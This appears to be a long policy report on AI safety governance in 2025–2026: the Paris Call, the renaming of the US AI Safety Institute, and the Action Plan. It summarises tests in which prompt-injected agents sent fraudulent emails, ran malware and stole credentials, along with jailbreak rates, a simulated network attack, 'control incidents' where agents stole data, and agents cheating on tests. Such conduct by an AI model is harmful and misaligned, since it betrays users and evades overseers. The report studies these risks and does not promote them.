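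Ó hÉigeartaigh had advised safety advocates not to try to steer the Indian summit back toward the goals of Bletchley. He expected a confused mixture of topics and watered-down results. He thought governments should deal with the most advanced models through separate channels, and that a narrower focus would make it easier to win over the Americans. By the end of 2026 his allies had followed his advice about separate channels, but it looked doubtful that this would help win over the Americans.

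### The Paris Call of November 2026

American policy eventually pushed France toward more regulation of AI. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. The next week Macron hosted G7 leaders in Evian. He urged them to regulate advanced AI together, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*, and Altman asked for an international forum to draw up guardrails. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that Macron also wanted European access to the blocked models through "trusted partners".

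France had two conflicting concerns, since a government that wants access to a model has a reason not to be too hard on its maker. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes Evian as continuing France's strategy since the 2025 summit of seating the heads of AI companies alongside heads of government. The G7 leaders left the Hiroshima process, their own voluntary framework for AI developers, out of their texts.

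On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems. France had not signed the call, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. On 9 November, Macron convened his own meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them on video, which produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

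| | Paris declaration, February 2025 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States that signed | 58, plus the EU and the African Union Commission | Nine |
| Main concerns | Access, jobs, energy, market concentration, information integrity | Cyberattacks, weapons, removal of safeguards, loss of control |
| Main commitments | A platform for public-interest AI; research on energy and jobs | Shared evaluations; shutdown mechanisms; incident reporting |
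| United States | Did not sign | Took part, did not sign |
| Britain | Did not sign | Signed |
| China | Signed | Did not sign |

The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six states and ten companies. It leaves out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and adds Sakana AI. The Dutch list is the better guide to the states because the Dutch government is itself a signatory. Neither list includes Germany, India or the European Commission.

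The signatories divided their promises into three groups:

1. **Evaluation.** They will build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to loss of control. They will publish the findings that are not sensitive in a standard format, so that people can compare them.
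2. **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and will have ways to shut down models within their control, including during training. Governments recognize that the law should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage.
3. **Warning.** Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

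The signatories acknowledged a need for accountability, a subject the European Commission had abandoned on the day of Vance's speech, but they proposed no law. The text does not mention bias or disinformation. After twenty-one months, these allies still used the term "AI safety" but had settled on a narrow meaning for it. Britain's signature makes its February 2025 explanation more believable, because it had complained then that the Paris declaration avoided national security, which this text addressed.

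The United States sent Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to take part but did not sign, and Stanciuc reported no reason. Three leading American companies signed, but Google and Meta did not. Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected a narrow focus on extreme risks to make American agreement easier, and this text was about as narrow as he could have asked for. The Americans' presence somewhat supports his view, although Bessent may have come mainly to hear what the allies were planning.

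According to Stanciuc's article, CeSIA objects that the Paris Call lacks teeth. Several passages in the text support this. Developers promised to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already admits outside testers can therefore carry on as before, and one that doesn't can argue that testing would be inappropriate. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help. They also set no shared limit on risk. The companies' pledge in Seoul had at least involved thresholds, though each company set its own.

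The Call's strongest commitment is to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized. What this requires depends on the country. In the EU, it adds little to the AI Act, which already binds companies that sell there. In the United States, where government testing is voluntary, there may be no standard for a company to break. CeSIA is right that the Call creates no new penalty, but published test results would still be useful because outsiders could see which companies had fallen short.

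After the meeting, the British government said it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call.

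## What happened to the government's AI safety institute?

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute three days after Vance's speech. The American institute, AISI, kept its name for almost four months, and for part of that time many people expected the Trump administration to close it. It has since been renamed twice, and neither new name includes the word "safety". Its staff still test AI models for dangerous abilities, and more companies have agreed to such tests than in 2024. But in June 2026 Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA), not the institute, the job of deciding which new models are powerful enough for his voluntary testing program, and the institute has had no permanent director since July 2026.

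### Would AISI close?

AISI's troubles began before Vance spoke. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving. Axios noted that the administration also left AISI's staff out of the American delegation to Paris. American officials had used the two earlier summits to promote the institute and its foreign partners, so the institute's absence was conspicuous. It is only modest evidence of hostility, though, because the French hosts had put little about model testing on the program.

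On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, or about one in seven. It was targeting recent hires, who made up most of AISI's staff. Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute seemed "effectively done for". Jason Green-Lowe, director of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, told him that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI.

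There was some reason to doubt that AISI would close. Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing a few weeks earlier. He said he wanted a "light-touch model" for AI, in which the United States sets standards and the rest of the world follows them. Setting those standards requires people who can measure what AI systems do.

The institute stayed open, but it is unclear how many people it lost. The figure of 500 was the upper end of a reported plan for all of NIST, and the government does not seem to have published a count for AISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, mentions departures but gives no number.

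### New wording for NIST's partners

AISI worked with a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits that help NIST develop ways to measure AI systems. In March 2025 NIST sent the members a new version of their research agreement. Will Knight reported in Wired that it no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members. The agreement asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

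The old agreement encouraged members to help find and fix discrimination by race, gender, age or wealth. NIST dropped that passage, along with work on labeling AI-made content and tracing its origin. It also asked one group to develop testing tools that would expand America's position in AI.

These edits match Vance's promise in Paris a month earlier to keep American AI free from "ideological bias". They are also the clearest case of the administration removing a subject along with a word, because some members had joined to work on "fairness". The agreement did not forbid studying discrimination, but a university team that wanted to do so with NIST could no longer cite the text in support.

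The phrase "AI safety" is harder to interpret because members could keep testing whether a model helps with a cyberattack without calling the work "safety." Lutnick soon made that kind of testing central to the institute's job.

### Lutnick's statement

Lutnick renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" and that CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), of Harvard's Kennedy School, found this language "somewhat contradictory".

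Lutnick's complaint doesn't fit AISI, which had no power to censor or regulate anyone. Its main tool was a pair of voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Lutnick may have meant the Biden administration's AI policy in general.

He gave the renamed center six tasks:

1. Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with AI companies, and lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security.
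3. Compare American AI with that of adversaries, and follow the use of foreign systems.
4. Look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and foreign influence in adversaries' AI.
5. Work with the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies on testing.
6. Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

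AISI had already been doing the first two. The comparisons with adversaries and the campaign against foreign rules were new, and the campaign is an unusual task for a testing laboratory. Vance had made the same demand of the Europeans in Paris. Despite the campaign, the center and the UK institute tested a Chinese model together in July 2026.

Lutnick also told CAISI to act as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, much as OpenAI had proposed in March.

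Under Lutnick, CAISI would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list still includes the weapons and cyberattacks that had worried Biden's officials, but no longer includes individual rights, which AISI had included in 2024, or the earlier job of developing standards for authenticating AI-made content.

| Function | AISI in 2024 | The center by late 2026 |
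|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Continued, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added |
| Guidance on how to test models | Under way | Continued |
| Joint tests with the UK institute | OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Continued, with a Chinese model |
| Tests of Chinese models | Not a main task | New |
| Opposition to foreign regulation | None | New |
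| Authentication of AI-made content | Part of its job | Dropped from the task list |
| Risks to individual rights | Part of its stated scope | Dropped from the task list |
| Public reports on models | Published | Paused in June 2026, with exceptions |
| Permanent director | Elizabeth Kelly | None |

### What did it find about Chinese models?

The Action Plan directed CAISI to study Chinese models, and on 30 September 2025 CAISI published its first large comparison of Chinese and American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

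Some of the results are about safety in the ordinary sense. CAISI built AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer, and gave them malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents based on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, the diverted agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

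CAISI also found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, and that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones did. In a later test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, NIST scored agreement with party talking points at about 26 percent. The administration had promised to fight ideological bias, and CAISI was measuring one kind, bias that comes from a rival government.

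Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. CAISI's staff described the same tests more cautiously. According to MeriTalk, they warned that including models in the report did not "assert their superiority over any other model", and that the measurements had known limitations.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers a later model and describes the center's method more fully. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The staff chose the benchmarks before seeing the results, so they could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. Two of the nine are not public, which matters because a developer may train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and its score then overstates its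 ability.

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed item response theory from educational testing, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The staff estimated an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task, and they assumed that the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The staff weighted the five fields equally and then placed the models on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task.

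OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than 12 times DeepSeek's, so it would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time. The margin of error was 28 points for each model, far too small to explain the gap.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
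|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 285 hard hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

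CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's figures put it level with models only two months old. The table suggests why the estimates differ. Every model scores above 90 percent on the mathematics test, where DeepSeek beats Claude Opus 4.6, while the large gaps are in hacking, rewriting programs and abstract puzzles.

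CAISI's estimate seems the better one, mainly because it used private tests and chose its benchmarks in advance. But CAISI built the hacking test and PortBench itself, and outsiders can't examine PortBench to see whether it favors some models. The eight-month figure also depends on weighting the five fields equally, and a buyer who needed only mathematics would see almost no gap.

The report found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model that CAISI judged most comparable, on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs. Seven months earlier, the cost comparison had favored the United States. The staff published the new result even though Lutnick would not have liked it, which is some evidence that they were not tailoring their findings to please him.

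But this test measured ability and price, and cybersecurity was the only field it covered that directly concerns one of Lutnick's "demonstrable risks". It did not assess whether DeepSeek V4 would deceive its user or help someone make a chemical weapon. A reader would have learned more about how dangerous the model was from the 2025 report.

### More companies and a renamed consortium

CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that CAISI had kept AISI's 2024 agreements, renegotiating them to fit Lutnick's directives, and had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The new agreements are voluntary, like the old ones, and cover joint research and testing before and after a model's release.

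xAI is the most interesting addition. Musk's companies had stayed out of AISI's partnerships in 2024, when Google, Apple and Meta joined. He was close to the Trump administration at first, so politics may explain his change of heart better than the institute's name does. Either way, the government gained access to models that it had not been testing before.

CAISI also signed agreements with OpenMined, a nonprofit, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the government. Under the GSA agreement, according to NIST, CAISI helps evaluate AI that agencies buy through a service called USAi. CAISI's results could therefore affect sales, even though it cannot order a company to do anything.

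In May 2026, after the institute itself had changed, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The government had described the consortium's purpose in 2023 as supporting "safe and trustworthy AI", but its purpose is now "AI innovation and adoption". According to The National, NIST said the name should "reflect the group's newly expanded goals".

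The word "expanded" is partly accurate. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six groups that will do the work:

- methods for testing AI systems
- AI's risks and effects
- the science behind measuring and evaluating AI
- bias and other weaknesses of generative tools
- documentation cards
- security against chemical and biological threats

This list includes bias again, fourteen months after NIST cut "AI fairness" from the members' agreement. NIST may mean ideological bias or errors in general, so the heading alone doesn't show that it has resumed work on discrimination. Chemical and biological security has its own group, under a title about innovation.

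The roughly 280 existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST asked them to sign an amendment accepting the changes. It will admit new members with relevant skills in the order they apply. FedScoop also pointed out that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how much the consortium did under its old name, which makes it hard to say what was lost in the renaming.

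### Who tests American models now?

CAISI began to lose influence just as its list of partners was growing. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the order on voluntary testing that followed Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model. He assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026). The NSA also decides which models count as "covered frontier models", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains, and developers then submit them voluntarily.

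A week later, officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on models while they carried out the order. CAISI would continue testing models internally and sharing the results within the government. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the story. The reported reason was concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials objected that Trump had given a new group the work that CAISI was already doing.

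A detailed public report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers choose their tools, which is a legitimate reason for secrecy. It is a weaker reason to stop all reports, because the center could publish scores and leave out methods, much as it did with DeepSeek.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on other grounds. On 26 June he wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who had helped give the instruction, and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd praised CAISI's public reports on Chinese models for helping businesses avoid unsafe ones. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, and he asked that CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible".

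On 23 July, despite the pause, the center and the UK institute published the results of a joint test of Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot, four days before the company planned to let anyone download it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it reached step 17 on average and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

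The best American models reached step 28.5 on average in the same simulation. To measure their full ability, the testers had switched off the outer safeguards that stay on in the public versions. The two governments therefore also told the public, in a report on a Chinese model, how well American models can attack a network. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to break into.

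CAISI also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after the reported instruction. So ABC News's claim that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad, although by August members of Congress were asking why its reports on models had stopped. CAISI published at least five evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and the summer of 2026. It disclosed more about them than about the American models that companies let it test before release, and the pause probably widened that difference.

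The center also continued to issue guidance. Early in 2026 it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft on how to run tests like those it had given DeepSeek. That November it released another NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is the help a model gives people beyond what they could do without it, the quantity that matters most for biological weapons. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence".

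### Three directors and a third name

The center has had trouble keeping a leader. Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and left less than a week later, according to 24matins' *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026) ("The head of AI standards in the United States is leaving"). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and gave no public reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became the center's acting head as well, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). He still held both jobs in November.

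By October the center had also become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The federal government had adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts considered the term more aspirational than accurate. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the label as part of an effort to change how the public sees the technology.

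NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks that Lutnick announced in 2025, almost word for word, with "AI" changed to "SI". The administration changed only the name in this second renaming, in 2026. People could reasonably disagree about what the first renaming meant because the administration had changed the institute's job at the same time.

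### Did the new name protect the work?

The new name may have helped the institute survive. Before the Paris summit, lawmakers from both parties had backed a bill to keep AISI but drop "safety" from its name. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, planned to reintroduce the bill with the name Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation had called the reported firings in February 2025 "a gift to China". In June he welcomed the focus of the renamed institute, CAISI, on security flaws and model testing, and asked Congress to give it enough resources and authority. A year later a Republican senator was defending CAISI, which he might have found harder under the old name.

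This evidence shows that the work was compatible with the new name, but not that it would have ended under the old one, since Lutnick already liked NIST and the leading companies wanted a federal body to deal with. The new name also didn't protect the center in June 2026, when officials told it to stop publishing and Trump gave the security agencies the central role in testing.

The critics' strongest argument concerns what the center no longer does. Nobody has taken over AISI's work on authenticating AI-made content. The phrase "demonstrable risks" also leaves out harms to individual rights, although a wrongful arrest caused by faulty facial recognition is easy to demonstrate. Lutnick seems to have used the phrase to mean national security risks that a laboratory can measure.

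The phrase has not kept the center from working on models that escape human control, a risk many people in 2025 considered speculative. In October 2026 the center joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten practices for handling "SI control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions that their users did not intend, such as stealing data or breaking into systems (NSA 2026). It has also published research on agents that cheat on tests. Still, a body that waits for a risk to be demonstrated will tend to write its guidance after the first accidents, and agents had been causing such incidents for months before the ten practices came out.

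It is harder to show that the renaming drove out expertise. Kelly left four months before it, the cuts of February 2025 affected new employees across the government, and Burns and Fall both joined and left under the new name. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) blames the administration's "gutting of agencies", among other things, for undermining trust in its ability to oversee AI risks. That describes the problem more fairly than the removal of "safety" from the name does. The tests of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 show that the center still had capable staff in 2026, but not how many.

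The institute has been short of money under each of its names. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News. Congress set aside up to $10 million for AISI in 2024, when it had fewer companies to deal with and no Chinese models to track.

In the autumn of 2026 the White House asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Some people think this could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Others worry that officials will soften its findings to please the technology industry. That risk is greater for findings about American models than Chinese ones, because bad news about DeepSeek suits the White House but the same news about OpenAI or xAI may not. The center also has its own reason to be tactful, since it relies on those American companies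 to submit their models voluntarily.

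## What does the July 2025 Action Plan say about risk?

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick gave CAISI its six tasks, the White House published the Action Plan, a much longer list of tasks for the whole government. Peter Wildeford had expected the plan to show what Vance's Paris speech meant for policy. It contains far more about dangerous AI models than the speech did, including several subjects Vance left out. But the White House gave nearly all of this work to federal agencies and let AI companies decide whether to help.

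### How the White House wrote the plan

Trump had asked for the plan within 180 days in Executive Order 14179, and his advisers finished it one day late. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios directs, led the work. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026) says the plan drew on more than 10,000 public comments. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, as the main staff drafter. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, then both Secretary of State and national security adviser, signed the introduction.

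Some of the plan's ideas had support from both parties before Trump took office. In December 2024 a House task force, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, made 89 recommendations on AI. The committee noted that many of these recommendations match the plan, including more work on evaluations.

The plan groups its proposals under three "pillars": faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The usual count is "more than 90" proposals, but Curl, who sorted them by agency, found 125 to 150, depending on how one counts joint projects. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, uses 103, which is the number of bullet points in the plan, including one that appears twice.

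Each bullet point is a "recommended policy action" for the government. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* notes that the plan is not itself an executive order, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) classes it as applying mainly to the government, so a company cannot violate it. The plan affects companies only when an agency changes what it buys, funds or enforces, and many of the proposals first need money from Congress or a further order from the president.

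### What the drafters took from Vance

The Action Plan, which Chiang reproduces in full, uses Vance's speech to justify its approach to regulation. Its introduction quotes his warning that onerous rules would benefit incumbents and mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", and adds that this is why Trump revoked Biden's "dangerous actions on day one".

Trump revoked the Biden order three weeks before Vance spoke, so the speech did not cause the revocation. Vance may have been giving reasons that Trump already had, but quoting him adds no evidence for them. His point about incumbents was also weaker by July 2025, because OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state safety rules.

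Elsewhere the Action Plan describes the Biden order more carefully, as one that "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This is a better argument than Vance's because the plan concedes that Biden had not yet imposed such a regime and objects to where he was heading.

Vance's other themes are all in the introduction too. The Action Plan promises to make American AI the "gold standard", keep it free of ideological bias, and ensure that it complements people's work rather than replacing it. Like Vance, it promises to prevent misuse and theft. It also says, as he did not, that the government must "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", which will take "constant vigilance".

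The word "safety" appears once in the body of the plan, in the phrase "safety-critical". But 29 of the 103 actions fall under ten headings that deal mainly with risk or security, on topics ranging from the inner workings of models to engineered viruses, compared with five under the heading on red tape. These counts are a weak guide to importance, since one instruction to repeal rules can matter more than ten to hold meetings. Still, they make it hard to argue that the administration had abandoned the subject of AI risk.

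It is harder to tell how much of this the agencies have done. The Wilson Center judged that by 27 August 2026 the administration had produced a finished result for seven of the 103 actions, carried out 54 in part, and had nine more in progress. The center could not verify the other 33 from public sources.

### Research on understanding and controlling models

The Action Plan says in its section on interpretability, control and robustness that the inner workings of frontier models "are poorly understood". Engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes it hard to predict what the model will do next. The plan says this makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and in other settings "where lives are at stake".

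The July 2025 Action Plan proposes a research program on AI interpretability, control and robustness under DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also calls for the next national AI research strategy to prioritize these topics, and for a "hackathon" in which academics would look for flaws in AI systems.

"Interpretability" means understanding how a model arrives at its output, and "robustness" means withstanding attempts to trick it. The important word is "control", which the plan does not define. Its reasoning is about reliable weapons and intelligence tools, not about a model that resists its operators. But the House Science Committee explains "control" as ensuring that AI systems "remain in human control", and losing that control was one of the dangers Vance had not mentioned.

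DARPA launched the program ten months later. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announces that university teams will work on 15 research problems. The agency had agreed on these problems with AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. The announcement defines the work on control broadly enough to include keeping "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". DARPA (2026), the report that lists the problems, cites the Action Plan as the origin of the program.

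DARPA argued that companies neglect these questions because the answers have no immediate commercial use. This is a good reason for the government to fund the research. A company gains from a model that works well for its customers, but much less from one that keeps working while an enemy tries to corrupt it.

The program was slow to produce research. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the program's website, listed 129 participating institutions in August 2026 and no active projects or published results. By the autumn DARPA and its partners had drawn up a second set of nine problems, which GovSignals lists. The set includes problems that many safety researchers would also choose, such as how to control AI that carries out research and experiments by itself, and how to check the scientific work of AI systems that know more than any human expert.

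The subject also has some funding outside DARPA. In September 2025 Kratsios and the White House budget director, Russell Vought, gave agencies a list of research priorities that included "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). The national research strategy had made less progress. In January 2026 the House committee could cite only a request for comments that the government had published three months before the Action Plan.

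### Testing frontier models

The Action Plan discusses testing in two places. Under "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", it proposes better methods and guidelines, secure sites for trying out new systems, and meetings of researchers and agencies at least twice a year. It also recommends that regulators "explore the use of evaluations" when applying existing law. This is one of the few passages in which the administration expects testing to support regulation, though the recommendation would not create any new rules.

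Near the end, the Action Plan warns that frontier models may soon create "novel national security risks", both through cyberattacks and through help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons. It calls for CAISI to lead tests of American models "in partnership with frontier AI developers", check foreign models for backdoors, and help recruit leading researchers into government.

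The Action Plan makes a new argument for testing American models. Because the United States leads in AI, it says, the dangers in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what the country's adversaries will soon have. CAISI later estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, which suggests how much warning this testing could give. If the gap stayed the same, a hacking ability that CAISI found in an American model in January would appear that September in a Chinese model that anyone can download.

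This reasoning fits weapons and cyberattacks better than loss of control. A government that fears an enemy's abilities wants to know what a model can do for that enemy, but has less reason to ask whether an American model would deceive the company that built it. The Action Plan does not list deception or escape among the dangers to test for, though Biden's order had covered both.

The Action Plan also does not say what should happen when a test finds something dangerous. Its passage on open models says the decision to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer" and encourages developers to let anyone download and modify their models. It gives good reasons, such as lower costs for startups and the needs of hospitals and banks that cannot send private data to another company. But nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it, so the test would have to come before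 the release, and the developer would have to act on the result.

In the plan's defense, Biden's institute had no power to stop a release either, and knowing about a danger is useful by itself. The government could warn power companies, or fix flaws in software before attackers find them. The second point probably matters more, but it depends on the government seeing every important model, and under the plan a company can decline.

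By 2026, CAISI had signed agreements with five leading developers, and secrecy became a bigger problem in practice than refusal. That June, Trump gave the security agencies the main role in testing. His order asked companies to share previews of powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House finished the rules for this in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it still had not published them a month later. Outsiders cannot judge whether the tests are any good without at least seeing the procedure.

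Work on methods has gone further. NIST published one paper on the statistics of evaluating language models and another on monitoring systems after their release. The monitoring paper comes closest to fulfilling the promise to watch for unforeseen risks, but it only describes current practice and its problems and does not set up a monitoring service. The Wilson Center counted the published tests of Chinese models as an achievement, but found no public record of how agencies use the results when they buy AI or protect infrastructure.

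### Incidents, theft and attacks on AI systems

The Action Plan anticipates that some AI systems will fail. It recommends that NIST include AI in the standards and toolkits of incident response teams, which contain cyberattacks and restore service, and that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency revise its response manuals to cover AI.

NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026, and *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) opens by quoting the plan. One difficulty is deciding what counts as an AI incident. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, pointed out that an AI system can be the target of an attack or can deceive people, for instance by writing convincing fake emails for a criminal. The working definition that NIST shared with the cybersecurity agency covers the first case but not the second, so a response team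 using it might prepare only for attacks on AI systems. In October 2026, the center and the security agencies issued practices for a third case, in which an AI agent causes the incident without any criminal involved.

The plan also proposed a center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, through which power companies, hospitals and other operators could share warnings about AI threats. The Wilson Center's review of the first year does not discuss this proposal.

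To prevent theft, the Action Plan asks the defense and homeland security departments, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to help AI developers protect themselves against hackers and disloyal employees. It also proposes standards for data centers that could withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. NIST has since written a first draft of an analysis of threats to AI data centers, with basic recommendations, and Trump has told agencies in a national security memorandum to form security partnerships with companies. These steps carry out much of what Brundage had hoped for when Vance promised protection against theft. As with testing, the plan sets no penalty for companies that guard their model weights badly.

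### Screening orders for DNA

The one place where the drafters wanted more compulsion than Biden is biosecurity. They warned that AI could help "malicious actors" make harmful pathogens, and they proposed three safeguards:

1. Every institution that receives federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers.
2. The government would enforce this instead of "relying on voluntary attestation", in which a supplier simply states that it follows the rules.
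3. Suppliers would have a way to share information about suspicious customers.

The third matters because a careful attacker would not order a whole virus from one company. They could split the sequence into ten harmless-looking pieces and order each from a different supplier. Each supplier could screen its order perfectly and find nothing, and the suppliers would notice the pattern only if they compared orders.

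By late August 2026 the Wilson Center had found no new government-wide framework with enforcement and no system for sharing information about customers. Two months before the plan, Trump had ordered his science office to revise or replace the 2024 framework, but that framework still applied to federal research money and relied on suppliers' attestations. Some of the work may be secret, but enforcement against universities could hardly be secret, since they would have to know the rules.

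Neglect seems a better explanation for the delay than ideology, because the proposal fits the administration's stated views well. It involves no judgment about anyone's opinions, puts no burden on AI companies and has supporters in both parties. The House Science Committee passed a bill on screening standards in both 2024 and 2025.

### Jobs

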